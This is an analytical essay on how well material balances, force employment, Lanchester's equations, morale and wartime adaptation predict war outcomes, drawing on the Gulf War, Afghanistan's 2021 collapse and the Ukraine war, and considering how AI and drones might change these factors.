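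Beckley's measure, which multiplies GDP by GDP per head, would have given Russia an advantage of about 24 to one over Ukraine in 2022, far more than the count of soldiers did. Russia's GDP in 2021 was about nine times Ukraine's at market exchange rates, and its GDP per head was about 2.6 times as high. Although the measure is a better index on average, it would have made an analyst more confident of a Russian victory. It concerns a state's resources over a long war and doesn't predict how soon its troops would reach the enemy's capital. It also leaves out what allies supply unless someone adds it.

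These tests probably understate how much material strength matters. If both governments can see who would win, the weaker one often gives in without a fight, so the case never enters a list of wars. The wars that do happen are disproportionately those in which the two sides disagreed about their chances. Similarly, if one state had a large and obvious lead in AI, it might matter mostly in crises that end in concessions, which a study of battles would miss.

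### Force employment

Biddle argues in *Military Power* (2004) that victory depends more on how an army fights than on how many troops and weapons it has. Since about 1900, artillery and machine guns have been able to destroy any force that moves in the open. Armies learned to survive by using what he calls the modern system. Attackers spread out, use cover, advance in small groups while other troops fire at the defenders to keep them under cover, and combine infantry, armour and artillery. Defenders hide, arrange their positions in depth and keep reserves to counter-attack. This is hard because small groups of soldiers have to act on their own initiative and different branches have to coordinate under fire.

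The theory predicts that better technology will do enormous damage to an army that fights in the open and much less to one that uses the modern system. Biddle checked this against battles where counting weapons would predict the wrong outcome. In July 1944, in Operation Goodwood, the British sent three armoured divisions into a narrow sector near Caen after one of the heaviest air bombardments of the war. They lost hundreds of tanks and failed to break through a deep German defence. In March 1918 the German army, with almost no tanks, broke through the British front after three years in which neither side's offensives had gained much ground.

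Ryan Grauer and Michael Horowitz later tested the theory in *What Determines Military Victory?* (2012). They examined how armies had fought in a sample of battles and found that those using the modern system were more likely to win. But Horowitz still thinks numbers matter. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, an interview about the war in Ukraine, he said that "quantity generally sets the odds", though he added that history has many examples of smaller armies, particularly better-trained ones, that defied them.

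In September 2022 Ukrainian forces broke through quickly near Kharkiv, where the Russians held a thin line with few reserves. In the summer of 2023 the Ukrainians attacked in the south with newly delivered Western tanks, against minefields and trenches many kilometres deep, and gained little. Biddle compares the two offensives in *Back in the Trenches* (2023) and argues that the depth of the defence explains the different results better than the weapons do. Depth probably explains a good part of the difference, but some of the Ukrainian brigades in the south were also new and hastily trained, and the Russians had more troops there than around Kharkiv.

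The theory is hard to use in forecasting because it requires knowing beforehand how an army will fight. Evidence that the loser coordinated badly is easy to find after a defeat. Renz argues that numbers dominate military analysis more because of the difficulty of judging this in advance than because of ignorance. Morale, leadership and corruption change over time, and their effects depend on the war. She adds that neither mathematical models nor broader assessments have solved the problem that Marshall described. O'Brien accused the experts of "counting tanks and planes and rhapsodizing on their technical specifications". Renz is right that there was no reliable alternative, but analysts who can't measure how well an army fights should give a wider range of possible results.

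### The Gulf War of 1991

Counting forces can also make a war look harder than it will be. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, journalists often described its army as the fourth largest in the world, with thousands of tanks and eight years of experience from its war with Iran. As the United States and its allies prepared to drive it out, several people published estimates of the likely casualties.

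| Forecast | American deaths expected |
|---|---|
| Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group | About 10,000 |
| Joshua Epstein, using a mathematical model of combat | About 1,000 to 4,100 |
| John Mearsheimer, shortly before the ground attack | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Actual deaths in combat | 148 |

Even the bottom of Epstein's range was about seven times too high. Mearsheimer came closest, writing in the New York Times that the ground war would take less than a week. It lasted 100 hours. He had an advantage over the others because he had already seen three weeks of the air war, but he also reasoned differently, arguing that the Iraqis were bad at mobile warfare and the Americans were good at it.

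Some of the error came from overcounting Iraqi troops. American commanders had believed that about 540,000 Iraqi soldiers were in and around Kuwait. A congressional study in 1992 estimated that only about 183,000 were left when the ground attack began, because many units had arrived below strength and large numbers of soldiers had deserted. But the overcount can't explain the whole result, because even against a third of the expected enemy, an attacking force of several hundred thousand would normally have lost far more people.

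One explanation for the coalition's light losses is its technology, although coalition units with older equipment did almost as well. The coalition had stealth aircraft, guided bombs, satellite navigation and tanks whose thermal sights could find targets through smoke and blowing sand. Its crews often hit Iraqi tanks from too far away for the Iraqis to see them. This explanation was popular in the 1990s and encouraged the idea that information technology had transformed war. But US Marines attacked in tanks designed in the 1950s, many without thermal sights, and their losses were light too.

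Another explanation is skill. American troops had trained for years in large, realistic mock battles, while many Iraqi units could barely coordinate a movement. Iraqi crews also piled sand around their tanks, which did not stop modern shells and made the tanks easier to spot. Some units posted no lookouts in front of their positions, so they learned of an attack only when one of their tanks exploded.

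Biddle's *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) combines these explanations. It uses a computer simulation of the battle of 73 Easting, where American cavalry destroyed much of a Republican Guard brigade with almost no losses. In the simulation, American losses rose sharply when the Iraqis dug in properly and posted lookouts, and also when the Americans fought without their thermal sights. These results suggest that technology produced such a one-sided outcome only because the Iraqis left so many easy targets. The simulation depends on its assumptions and covers a single battle, but Biddle's explanation fits the record better than technology alone because it can account for the Marines.

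If technology alone produced the result in 1991, a large lead in AI might produce similar victories against anyone. If Biddle is right, AI that finds and hits targets faster would be devastating against an army that leaves its tanks in the open, but the same lead would matter much less against an army that hides them well. A forecaster would then learn more from watching how the weaker side trains to hide and disperse than from comparing the two sides' software.

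### Lanchester's laws

Some of the clearest claims about AI and mass rest on equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester devised during the First World War. According to the Army War College's *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, he was trying to describe how machine guns and artillery had changed warfare. A force twice as large had been twice as powerful before these weapons, and was four times as powerful with them.

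The reason is that numbers help twice when everyone can aim at everyone else. A larger force fires more shots, and the enemy's shots are spread over more targets. Suppose that force A has A members and each destroys enemies at the rate *a*, while force B has B members and each destroys enemies at the rate *b*. Each side then loses members at a rate that depends on how many enemies are shooting:

dA/dt = −bB  and  dB/dt = −aA

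Dividing one equation by the other removes time and leaves aA dA = bB dB. Adding up the losses from the start of the battle, when the forces had A₀ and B₀ members, gives

a(A₀² − A²) = b(B₀² − B²)

Under Lanchester's square law, if both sides fight to the end, A wins when aA₀² is larger than bB₀², where A₀ and B₀ are the sides' starting numbers and a and b are the lethality of each member. A force's strength is proportional to its members' lethality and to the square of their number, so a force half the size of its opponent needs members four times as lethal to match it.

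The square law does not apply when soldiers fight one against one, as with swords in a narrow pass, because the extra members of the larger force have to wait their turn. It also fails when gunners fire into an area without aiming at anyone in particular. Then a crowded force suffers more hits simply because it offers more targets, and this cancels one of the two benefits of numbers. In these cases each side's losses depend on both A and B, and the same steps lead to the linear law:

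a(A₀ − A) = b(B₀ − B)

Under the linear law, doubling the number of soldiers is worth no more than doubling the quality of each. If three attackers are an even match for one defender, as in the old three-to-one rule, then a good defensive position makes each defender three times as lethal under the linear law and nine times under the square law.

### 300 aircraft against 950

The RAND report by Burdette and colleagues uses the square law to argue that AI could favour quantity over quality. In its example, as ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes it, 300 autonomous fighters meet 950 cheaper drones, and each fighter is nine times as lethal as a drone. Strength is lethality times the square of the number of units, so the fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500. The drones win, and about 304 of them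 survive, which is the square root of the difference.

The 300 fighters destroy about 646 drones before the last fighter is lost. That is little more than two drones per fighter, even though each fighter is nine times as lethal as a drone. The fighters would do much better against fewer drones at a time.

The result is very sensitive to the inputs. The two forces are evenly matched when each fighter is about ten times as lethal as a drone, since (950 ÷ 300)² is 10.03. The table shows how changing other assumptions affects the result.

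| Assumption | Winner | Aircraft left |
|---|---|---|
| Square law, fighters 9 times as lethal | Drones | About 304 |
| Square law, fighters 11 times as lethal | Fighters | About 89 |
| Linear law, fighters 9 times as lethal | Fighters | About 194 |
| Square law, 9 times as lethal, drones arrive in two equal waves | Fighters | About 200 |

The case for the drones therefore depends on whether an advantage in quality can be much greater than nine to one. RAND takes that figure from 1945, when the German Me 262, the first jet fighter in regular service, had roughly that advantage over the American P-51D Mustang. Three times as many Mustangs would have offset it. The report suggests that nine to one is about the best anyone can expect against a sophisticated opponent.

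One aircraft from 1945 is weak evidence for a ceiling. History Guild's *Frederick Lanchester and why quantity has a quality all of its own* describes an earlier RAND analysis of a possible air war between the United States and China, which assumed that American F-22 fighters had an advantage of 27 to one. China's numbers still prevailed in that analysis, but under the square law it takes more than five times as many aircraft to cancel an advantage of that size. It is also unclear how far the Me 262 supports the argument from numbers, because Allied pilots shot down many of the jets during takeoff or landing, when their speed was no help, and Germany was short of fuel and trained pilots.

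RAND's argument about cost is stronger. A robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would cost an estimated 4.7 times less than a crewed Chinese J-20, ScienceBlog reports. Beating superior aircraft with numbers used to require spending more than the opponent. If three of these drones can match one fighter that is nine times as lethal, they do so for about 64 percent of its price. For the price of 300 J-20s, a country could buy 1,410 drones, which under the square law would easily defeat the J-20s and have more than 1,000 left.

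Under the linear law, the fighters would still win that second battle, with about 143 left. At equal cost, nine times the lethality outweighs 4.7 times the numbers unless the numbers are squared. Cheap drones therefore make mass much more attractive, but the winner still depends on which law applies.

The price comparison may understate the advantage of drones, because an air force doesn't have to train pilots for them and could store them for years, as it does missiles. It may also overstate that advantage, because air forces may be tempted to load cheap aircraft with expensive equipment, which RAND warns against. In 1979 the Pentagon official Norman Augustine found that the price of new fighter aircraft had risen about tenfold every twenty years since 1910. CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law* recounts his joke that by 2054 the whole US defence budget would buy one aircraft. If the price of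 robotic fighters rose at that rate, each would cost as much as today's J-20 in about thirteen years.

Under the square law, a lead in AI helps less than a proportionally equal lead in production, because a force's strength rises in proportion to the lethality of each unit but with the square of the number of units. Better software can make every aircraft in a fleet more lethal at almost no extra cost per copy, but a country with half as many drones as its opponent would need software that made each one four times as effective as the opponent's. That may be possible if the opponent's software is poor, or if better software defeats the other side's jamming. It is much harder when both sides have competent systems, and AI benchmark scores don't measure how close any country is to achieving it.

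### What the equations leave out

The square law assumes that every member of both forces can shoot at the enemy from the start. A swarm meets that assumption only if its drones take off, stay in contact and arrive together. In the two-wave example, the first 475 drones fight all 300 fighters and lose, and then the second 475 lose to the survivors. The total number of drones and their lethality are the same as before, but the timing turns a victory into a heavy defeat. The Russian columns north of Kyiv had a similar problem because they had few roads to use.

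In the Battle of Britain, the Pacific air war and the Korean War, massing aircraft did not bring the advantage that the square law predicts. This may be because pilots in a large formation lose sight of one another and chase the same targets. Better communications and software could reduce both problems and bring autonomous aircraft closer to the square law than crewed ones were. But a small departure from the law would reverse the result of RAND's example. If strength depended on numbers to the power of 1.9 instead of 2, the 300 fighters would narrowly win.

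The equations also treat each loss as a separate event. Drones that run the same software share its flaws, so a new form of jamming, or an error that appears only in fog, could disable hundreds at once. A fleet with several kinds of drone is less vulnerable to this but more expensive to build and maintain. The equations ignore ammunition limits too. A fighter that carries eight missiles can't destroy a ninth drone, however lethal the fighter is, which is a reason to think the equations understate the value of numbers against a few excellent aircraft.

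For attacks with missiles or one-way drones, a better starting point is the salvo model of Wayne Hughes, a US Navy officer, which the Army War College sets beside Lanchester's laws. In its simplest version, the defender can stop up to a fixed number of weapons in each wave, and the rest get through. If a base can stop 100 drones at a time, a wave of 90 scores no hits and a wave of 110 scores ten. An attacker with 200 drones would score no hits by sending two waves of 100, but 100 hits by sending them all together. A small error in estimating either side's capacity can therefore make a forecast of no damage badly wrong.

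All of these models take the way a force fights as given. *The Art of Swarming* (Jensen 2026), a CSIS report, argues that cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made it deadly to mass troops, and that drone swarms could restore the offensive if commanders have a clear idea of how to use them. Its argument therefore also depends on force employment. Air forces could test the value of swarms before a war by flying mock battles between a few good aircraft and increasing numbers of cheap ones, with jamming and limited ammunition, and recording how losses change as the swarm grows. If doubling the swarm offset a fourfold increase in the quality of the opposing aircraft, RAND's case for mass would be much stronger. If it offset only a twofold increase, buyers would need a larger difference in price before giving up their best aircraft.

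## Morale and the will to fight

Lanchester's equations assume that both forces fight until one is gone. Real armies usually stop long before that, because soldiers run away or surrender, or because their government gives up.

The will to fight can mean cohesion, which is soldiers' readiness to stay together and keep fighting, or it can mean leaders' resolve or a population's support for the war. Any of these can fail while the others hold, and any can decide a war against the material odds. Cohesion failed in June 2014, when about 1,500 Islamic State fighters took the Iraqi city of Mosul from a garrison many times larger because most of its soldiers fled. In June 1940 the French government asked for an armistice although it still had a large navy and an empire, while the British government, which had lost the same battle, decided to fight on. In 1968 American and South Vietnamese forces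 defeated the Tet offensive, a wave of attacks on South Vietnam's cities, but the attacks persuaded many Americans that the war would not end soon, and public support for it never recovered.

### Afghanistan's 300,000 soldiers and police

In April 2021 President Joe Biden announced that all American troops would leave Afghanistan by September. According to the news site SpaceWar, the Afghan security forces had more than 307,000 members at the end of April.

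Jonathan Schroden, an analyst at the research organisation CNA, had already estimated how many Afghan soldiers and police could fight. In *Afghanistan's Security Forces Versus the Taliban*, published in January 2021, he started with the 288,702 personnel recorded in July 2020. He subtracted the air force and support staff, and assumed that a tenth of the rest would be sick or on leave at any time. That left about 96,000 soldiers and 83,000 police, against around 60,000 core Taliban fighters and 90,000 local militiamen. The government appeared to outnumber the Taliban's core fighters by nearly five to one, but counting only its available soldiers reduced that ratio to about 1.6 to one.

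Even that may have been too generous. In the BBC's *Afghanistan's ghost soldiers undermined fight against Taliban*, the former finance minister Khalid Payenda claimed that most of the 300,000 did not exist, because generals had invented "ghost soldiers" and kept their wages. Payenda had reason to blame the generals, and Schroden thought a new biometric payroll system had made the count more reliable. But auditors later found that people could still enter fictitious records in the system, so the true number is still unknown.

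### How long would Kabul hold?

After the collapse, the Wall Street Journal reviewed summaries of nearly two dozen classified assessments in an article that Fox News reprinted. Officials had already described estimates to reporters for The Hill's *Intel analysis* in June and Reuters' *Taliban could take over Kabul in 90 days* (2021) in August. The table combines these accounts.

| Date in 2021 | Who made the estimate | What they expected |
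|---|---|---|
| Late April | Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) | Afghan forces would probably hold Kabul while the Taliban focused elsewhere |
| 17 May | CIA | The government would fall by the end of the year |
| 8 June | DIA | Forces might collapse in key provinces, but Kabul would hold |
| June | US intelligence agencies together | The government could fall 6 to 12 months after the withdrawal; an earlier estimate had allowed up to two years |
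| 7 July | DIA | The government would hold Kabul |
| 23 July | Afghan leaders, in a DIA report | The foreign minister expected the government to fall in September, the vice-president in October |
| 11 August | US intelligence, according to a defence official | The Taliban could isolate Kabul in 30 days and take it in 90 |

The Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August, four days after the last of these estimates. Even the Afghan leaders who expected their government to fall thought it would last at least two weeks longer than it did.

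Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, called the intelligence "fundamentally accurate" about the direction of events. The White House later conceded, according to AFP's *US admits massive intelligence failure in disastrous Afghan exit*, that "clearly we didn't get things right". Both descriptions are fair. The CIA in particular had warned of collapse for more than a year, but the timing mattered because the administration had planned to keep its embassy well staffed for weeks or months after the troops left. It had to send thousands of soldiers back for a hurried evacuation.

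The agencies made at least two avoidable mistakes. The DIA concentrated on tactical military questions and didn't explore scenarios in which the government collapsed, so it was poorly prepared to predict when that might happen. Several estimates also measured the time to collapse from the day the last American soldier would leave. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, argued afterwards that the count should have started with Biden's announcement in April, because "that's when the psychology changed for everybody in Afghanistan".

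### Why the Afghan army collapsed

SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023) attributes the collapse in Afghan soldiers' morale largely to the American deal with the Taliban in February 2020 and the withdrawal that followed. SIGAR, which was the US government's watchdog for reconstruction spending in Afghanistan, also describes an army that was losing the means to fight. President Biden, by contrast, blamed the soldiers. He said the day after Kabul fell that the United States had given them every tool they could need but could not give them the will to fight.

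American aircraft carried out 7,423 strikes in 2019 and 1,631 in 2020, almost half of those before the deal. The Afghan air force had to make up the difference. It also had to fly in ammunition and food, because the Taliban had cut many of the roads. Then the foreign contractors who maintained its aircraft left. Sami Sadat, a former Afghan general, told SIGAR that 60 percent of the Black Hawk helicopters stopped flying within months. Contractors had also run the computer system that tracked supplies, and after they left, Afghan officials could hardly use it. One former official said that his ministry had what it needed but didn't know where it was.

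The Taliban used these shortages to persuade soldiers to surrender. In *Lessons from the Collapse of Afghanistan's Security Forces* (2021), Schroden describes how Taliban fighters would cut the road to an outpost and then send village elders to talk to the garrison. "Your situation is bad," one elder told soldiers, "reinforcements aren't coming." Soldiers who gave up their weapons often received money and safe passage home, and the Taliban filmed them for its propaganda.

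A garrison in this position has to guess what other garrisons will do. If it expects them to hold, holding out makes sense, because help may come. If it expects them to give up, it has reason to surrender early, because the last to surrender will get the worst terms. Bank runs work in much the same way, and their timing is also hard to predict, even when everyone can see that the bank is weak. The Taliban controlled 77 of Afghanistan's roughly 400 districts in mid-April and 104 in mid-June. From 6 August it took 33 of the 34 provinces in ten days.

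Many Afghan soldiers did fight. The Red Cross alone treated more than 4,000 wounded Afghans in the first ten days of August. Soldiers in the northern city of Kunduz told a resident that they had run out of bread. In the south, the army's 215th Corps held together and fought for two days after President Ashraf Ghani fled the country, until it was ordered to stop.

Morale had also been poor for reasons that more helicopters would not have fixed. Commanders stole their soldiers' pay and food, and many soldiers had received no wages for months. A former interior minister told SIGAR that "nobody wanted to die for Ghani". The Taliban's fighters, by contrast, were volunteers who often served beside their brothers and cousins.

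It is hard to say how much each cause contributed, but an earlier Afghan government offers a rough comparison. After Soviet troops left in 1989, the communist president Mohammad Najibullah held Kabul until 1992, when his government fell apart after Moscow had stopped sending aid. This suggests that even an unpopular government's soldiers may keep fighting while supplies last. Schroden had compared the Soviet and American withdrawals, and expected the army to hold out around the cities until 2022.

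The Pentagon and the State Department mostly refused to answer SIGAR's questions, so it relied heavily on former Afghan officials, who had strong reason to emphasise what the Americans had taken away. This weakens its account, but the airstrike figures don't depend on those officials' word, and the Pentagon itself had warned in 2020 that the Afghan air force could not manage without contractors.

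### The evidence about Ukraine

Six months after Kabul fell, most American intelligence agencies made the opposite mistake about Ukraine. Berrier, the head of the DIA, told senators in March 2022 that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight, and that this had been a bad assessment.

Public evidence weighed against that assessment. The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology asked Ukrainians in December 2021 what they would do if Russian troops entered their town. A third said they would resist with weapons, and half said they would resist in some way. By early February these shares had risen to 37 and 58 percent. People don't always do what they tell pollsters, but Ukraine had roughly 30 million adults, so even if only one in ten of those who promised armed resistance followed through, about a million people would have fought.

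The State Department's small intelligence bureau took such evidence seriously. Its own polling showed that people in eastern Ukraine had become more hostile to Russia and more willing to fight. Vox reported in 2024 that the bureau had disagreed with the other American intelligence agencies, which expected a quick Russian victory.

Western trainers had another kind of evidence because they had worked with Ukrainian soldiers for years. In his foreword to Cohen and O'Brien's study, Strachan writes that Britain treated its advisers' reports as a matter of "defence engagement", or relations with a partner, rather than as evidence of Ukraine's readiness for war. The reports went into a separate file, and nobody shared them at a higher level. *What Analysts Missed Before Russia's Invasion*, an opinion column in The Cipher Brief, describes a similar problem in Washington, where agencies seldom direct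 their analysts at friendly countries and so knew less than they could have about an army the United States had been helping to train.

Polls and trainers' judgments were not reliable guides to who would fight either. In a 2014 Gallup International survey, 62 percent of Ukrainians and 76 percent of Afghans said they would fight for their country. American generals also praised the Afghan and Iraqi soldiers they were training, and those forces then collapsed. Trainers know their units well, but in assessing them they are also judging their own work.

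Soldiers' actions are probably better evidence of their will to fight than what they or their trainers say. The Afghan forces had been losing about 30 percent of their members a year, and desertions made up two-thirds of the army's losses in 2020, so roughly one soldier in five was deserting each year. Outposts were falling to the Taliban almost daily. Ukraine's army, by contrast, had held a front line in the Donbas for more than seven years.

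### Attempts to measure will

The military writer B. H. Liddell Hart called the human will the "chief incalculable" of war, as *Structuring Cultural Analyses*, an article in a US Marine Corps journal, notes. RAND nevertheless tried to make it easier to assess. *Will to Fight* (Connable, McNerney and colleagues, 2018) presents a model, built for the US Army, of military units' will to fight. Its 29 main factors include training, leadership and the soldiers' trust in one another, and range from the individual soldier to the society behind the army. A companion study, McNerney, Connable and colleagues' *National Will to Fight*, uses 15 variables to model governments' decisions to continue or stop a war. Both models include popular support, but neither focuses on it.

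Analysts use the models like checklists to assess each factor, but the models don't turn those assessments into a probability that a unit will break.

Connable and colleagues also found that most military war games and simulations left will out or included only a crude substitute for it. In many of them, soldiers fight on until they die. When the researchers added will to simulated battles, the results always changed, sometimes by a lot. This shows that leaving will out is a strong assumption, but not that the researchers' model is right, because they had programmed the simulated soldiers to react to fear and stress, and any such rule would change the results. To test the model, analysts would have to rate actual units before a battle and then check whether the units with low ratings broke first. *Human Behavior Representation Using the RAND Will to Fight Model* (Hodges, Connable and colleagues,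 2019) took the work on will further into military simulation.

Even a good rating could soon be out of date because, as Renz argues, morale changes with time and context. Ukraine's forces put up almost no resistance in Crimea in 2014 but fought hard eight years later. Desertion rates can also be misleading. In January 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave, more than a fifth of the 880,000 that Zelensky had given as the army's size a year earlier. The Afghan figure covers desertions over a year and the Ukrainian one covers everyone missing at one time, so they aren't strictly comparable. But an analyst who had learned from Kabul to treat mass desertion as a sign of imminent collapse would have been wrong about Ukraine.

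Explaining a result by an army's will to fight can also be circular. People infer the will from whether the army held or ran, then use it to explain why the army did so. Will can explain the result only if an analyst can judge it before the result is known.

Schroden did so in January 2021. He used the political scientist Jasen Castillo's theory that an army's cohesion depends on how firmly the regime controls its people and how much independence it gives its military. Schroden judged that the Afghan government did badly on both, which made its army what Castillo calls "apathetic". According to the theory, such an army "collapses quickly as probability of victory decreases", and only its best units fight with determination. The Afghan army's collapse seven months later fit this description fairly well.

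But Schroden's overall forecast was too optimistic. Cohesion was only one of his five factors. He gave the Taliban a strong advantage in cohesion, gave the government a slight advantage in size and a strong one in technology, and concluded that the Taliban would be slightly stronger after an American withdrawal. He later wrote that he should have added morale and propaganda as separate factors, which would have tipped the balance heavily towards the Taliban. That may be true, but it is easy to choose the right factors once the result is known. A simpler correction would be to let a very low score for cohesion reduce the value of every other factor, because numbers and equipment are worth very little if soldiers won't stay at their posts.

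Forecasters have a mixed record of judging the will to fight. Schroden was right about Afghan cohesion and the State Department's bureau was right about Ukraine, while the DIA was wrong about both countries. Three forecasters and two wars are far too few to establish how reliable such judgements are, but they suggest that an analyst can sometimes tell that an army is prone to collapse, though not when it will happen. A conditional forecast, such as one that an army will collapse soon after it loses its air support, seems more realistic than a forecast of the date.

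### Do uncrewed forces make morale less important?

Robots don't desert, and a government doesn't have to explain their loss to grieving families. If AI lets robots take over the most dangerous jobs, the cohesion of front-line units might matter less.

Ukraine has provided some early evidence for this. In July 2025 its 3rd Assault Brigade reported that it had captured a Russian position in the Kharkiv region using only aerial drones and ground robots, and that Russian soldiers had surrendered to the machines. No Ukrainian soldier needed the courage to charge a trench. However, the attack succeeded because the defenders gave up, so their morale was still decisive.

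Governments also seem to tolerate losing uncrewed aircraft more easily than crewed ones. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in 2019, President Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that a pilot on board would have made a big difference. In the spring of 2025 the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, shot down seven American Reaper drones in less than six weeks. Losing seven crews would surely have caused an uproar, but few Americans seemed to notice the loss of the drones. But the drones were worth more than $200 million, and the New York Times later reported that cost was one reason Trump ended the campaign against the Houthis in May. Losing expensive machines can also weaken a government's resolve, though more slowly than deaths do.

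The main counterargument is that uncrewed forces still depend on people, who can lose heart or leave. Most of Afghanistan's Black Hawk helicopters, for example, were useless within months of the contractors' departure. A military that relies on AI will need technicians, software suppliers and perhaps a foreign ally's data centres. It could lose them suddenly, which would leave soldiers who had counted on the machines in much the same position as the Afghan garrisons. Drone crews are also targets. By 2025 Russia had a specialised drone unit, Rubicon, that deliberately targeted Ukrainian operators.

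Drones have also made life worse for the infantry who remain. They watch the roads behind the front so closely that relieving troops is often as dangerous as fighting, and in 2025 some Ukrainian soldiers spent months in the same position. Fedorov's 200,000 absentees came from an army that used drones on a larger scale than almost any other. Drones may have kept that number from being higher, but they had not solved the problem. Ground robots might solve it if they became capable of holding positions and bringing up supplies without people nearby. A good way to test this would be to compare desertion rates between similar brigades with many and few such robots.

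AI will probably have less effect on leaders and populations than on front-line units. Iran went on fighting under AI-assisted bombing in 2026 longer than many people expected. In Ukraine, Gallup found in July 2025 that only 24 percent of people wanted to fight until victory, down from 73 percent in 2022, while 69 percent wanted negotiations as soon as possible. Yet Ukraine was still fighting months later, partly because many of those who wanted talks rejected Russia's terms. Robots can spare a country's soldiers, but they can't protect all of its cities and power stations from enemy drones. If both armies lose fewer people, their governments may find it easier to continue, so a war between uncrewed forces could last longer than forecasters expect.

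## How opponents adapt during a war

A longer war also gives both armies more time to learn. Adaptation usually begins when one side's new weapon or tactic works. The other side notices its losses and works out the cause, and eventually some unit or company finds a counter. By the time the counter has spread through most of that side's army, much of the original advantage is gone. The first side then looks for something new, and the cycle starts again.

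In Ukraine, Russia quickly learned to counter Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers by satellite navigation. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress in 2024 that about 70 percent of the shells worked as intended when Ukraine first used them, but that Russian jamming had cut that to 6 percent six weeks later. *Assessing Russian Military Adaptation in 2023* (Kofman 2024) gives the same 6 percent figure for August 2023. An analyst who knew exactly how many shells Ukraine had but relied on their early success rate would have overestimated their later effect almost twelvefold.

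An army can counter a weapon without new technology. In 2022 Ukraine used American guided rockets to destroy Russian headquarters and ammunition dumps. By the following summer the Russians had hardened many of their command posts, connected them by wire and spread out their supplies. The rockets still did a lot of damage to Russian artillery, but Kofman writes that strikes on commanders never again had the effect they had at first.

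A forecast based on the balance of forces at the start of a war reflects how well weapons work against an enemy that has not yet responded to them. This matters little if the war ends before the enemy adapts, as the Gulf War did in 1991, but the forecast becomes less useful the longer a war lasts.

### The 2023 counteroffensive

After Ukraine's victories around Kharkiv and Kherson in the autumn of 2022, many people who wrote about the war began to underestimate Russia. Ben Hodges, a retired commander of US Army forces in Europe, expected Ukraine to retake Crimea by the end of the next summer. The Washington Post later reported that in the best case in American, British and Ukrainian war games for the 2023 offensive, Ukrainian troops would reach the Sea of Azov in 60 to 90 days and cut the Russian army in the south in two. US intelligence agencies were less hopeful and put the chance of success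 at about 50 percent. The offensive failed, which doesn't prove that estimate wrong but does count against the people who were confident.

According to Kofman, one Ukrainian corps was to break through the first Russian line south of the town of Orikhiv, a second was to get through the remaining lines, and a reserve was to exploit the gap. The planners hoped to reach the city of Melitopol, and would have considered reaching the nearer town of Tokmak a relative success. The attack began in early June, but the first attempt to break through failed, and the Ukrainians then fought from one tree line to the next for four months. They took the village of Robotyne and stopped well short of Tokmak.

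The Russian army that Ukraine attacked in the summer of 2023 was very different from the one that had fled from Kharkiv. Some Russian units at Kharkiv had only 25 to 40 percent of their soldiers. Russia then mobilised about 300,000 people. One regiment near Robotyne, which had three infantry battalions before the war, now had the equivalent of six or more to defend 11 kilometres of front. The Russians had also made their minefields about 500 metres deep instead of the usual 120, too deep for the explosive charges that Ukraine's vehicles used to clear a path. They stacked mines three high to destroy the clearing vehicles.

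Planners might have noticed most of this, but the Russians also hid their positions well. They flew drones over their own trenches to check what the Ukrainians could see, then hid whatever was visible. The long defensive lines in the rear were clearly visible in satellite images, but the positions in front of them were much stronger than they looked. Kofman thinks this probably misled Ukrainian and Western planners. The planners also expected Russian morale to be poor, possibly because they had misread the Russian rout at Kharkiv, which owed a lot to a shortage of Russian soldiers. Some Russian units fled in June, but most held their positions.

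It is still unclear whether a better plan would have worked. Ukraine split its forces between three areas, kept its experienced brigades at Bakhmut in the east and gave much of the main attack to new ones. Kofman counts all of these as mistakes but doubts that a more concentrated attack would have broken through. Russia's attack on the city of Avdiivka, which began in October 2023 with large armoured groups, supports his doubt. Russia took the city after four months but did not break through, and Kofman compares its losses of armoured vehicles to the equipment of more than one field army. Two very different armies failed to break through within a few months of each other, so the strength of the defence was probably a bigger problem than the Ukrainian plan.

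### The front by December 2026

Russia recovered its ability to defend sooner than its ability to attack. Even its defence was wasteful, because commanders kept ordering counterattacks to retake lost trenches when they could have withdrawn to prepared lines. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Russian Military* (October 2025) concluded that Russia had rebuilt its army for slow fighting along a fixed front, with small, scattered assault teams replacing the armoured groups of 2022. The army could take ground slowly and with heavy losses, but in adapting to this kind of war it had probably lost the ability to move large armoured forces quickly.

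The think tank also warned forecasters against concluding that such an army was no threat to NATO. Russia's inability to manoeuvre against Ukraine's experienced troops doesn't show what its army could do against a less prepared opponent.

CSIS's *Russian Blood and Treasure* shows how slowly armies were advancing by the first half of 2026. Russian troops advanced about 50 metres a day towards the city of Kostiantynivka and 90 towards Sloviansk. Ukraine's most successful attack in early 2026 also averaged about 90 metres a day. In the opening phases of the war, armies had advanced between 3,000 and more than 7,000 metres a day. CSIS estimates that Russia had suffered 1.4 million casualties by June 2026, including 400,000 to 450,000 deaths, and that it was losing 30,000 to 34,000 soldiers a month while recruiting about 27,000.

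In April and May 2026 Russia lost about 400 square kilometres more than it gained. This made the Institute for the Study of War's analysis partly out of date, since it had described a Russian strategy of slow advances that Ukraine could not reverse. The institute also forecast that Russia's methods would not bring a rapid Ukrainian collapse, which has been correct so far.

President Putin said in October 2026 that his army would take the rest of the Donbas in much less than a year and a half. According to Meduza's *Moscow and Kyiv enter winter locked in a fierce new battle* (2026), the autumn attack meant to achieve this had not broken through at the town of Dobropillia by early December. Further north, a Ukrainian offensive had pushed one Russian army back 12 to 15 kilometres over several months.

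Even the direction of movement is now hard to establish. The Institute for the Study of War found that in October Russian forces took or consolidated about 140 square kilometres and lost 167 (Первак, *Війська РФ втрачають позиції на полі бою другий місяць поспіль*). Its data for November show a net Russian gain of less than 20 square kilometres (Saillofest, 2026, *Les pertes de l'armée russe ont doublé en un an*), but another count shows Russia losing 88 square kilometres that month (Костенко, 2026, *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій*). Part of the difference may come from how analysts treat places that small groups of soldiers have entered but do not control. Such places made up more than a third of the ground that Russia took in November, by the institute's count.

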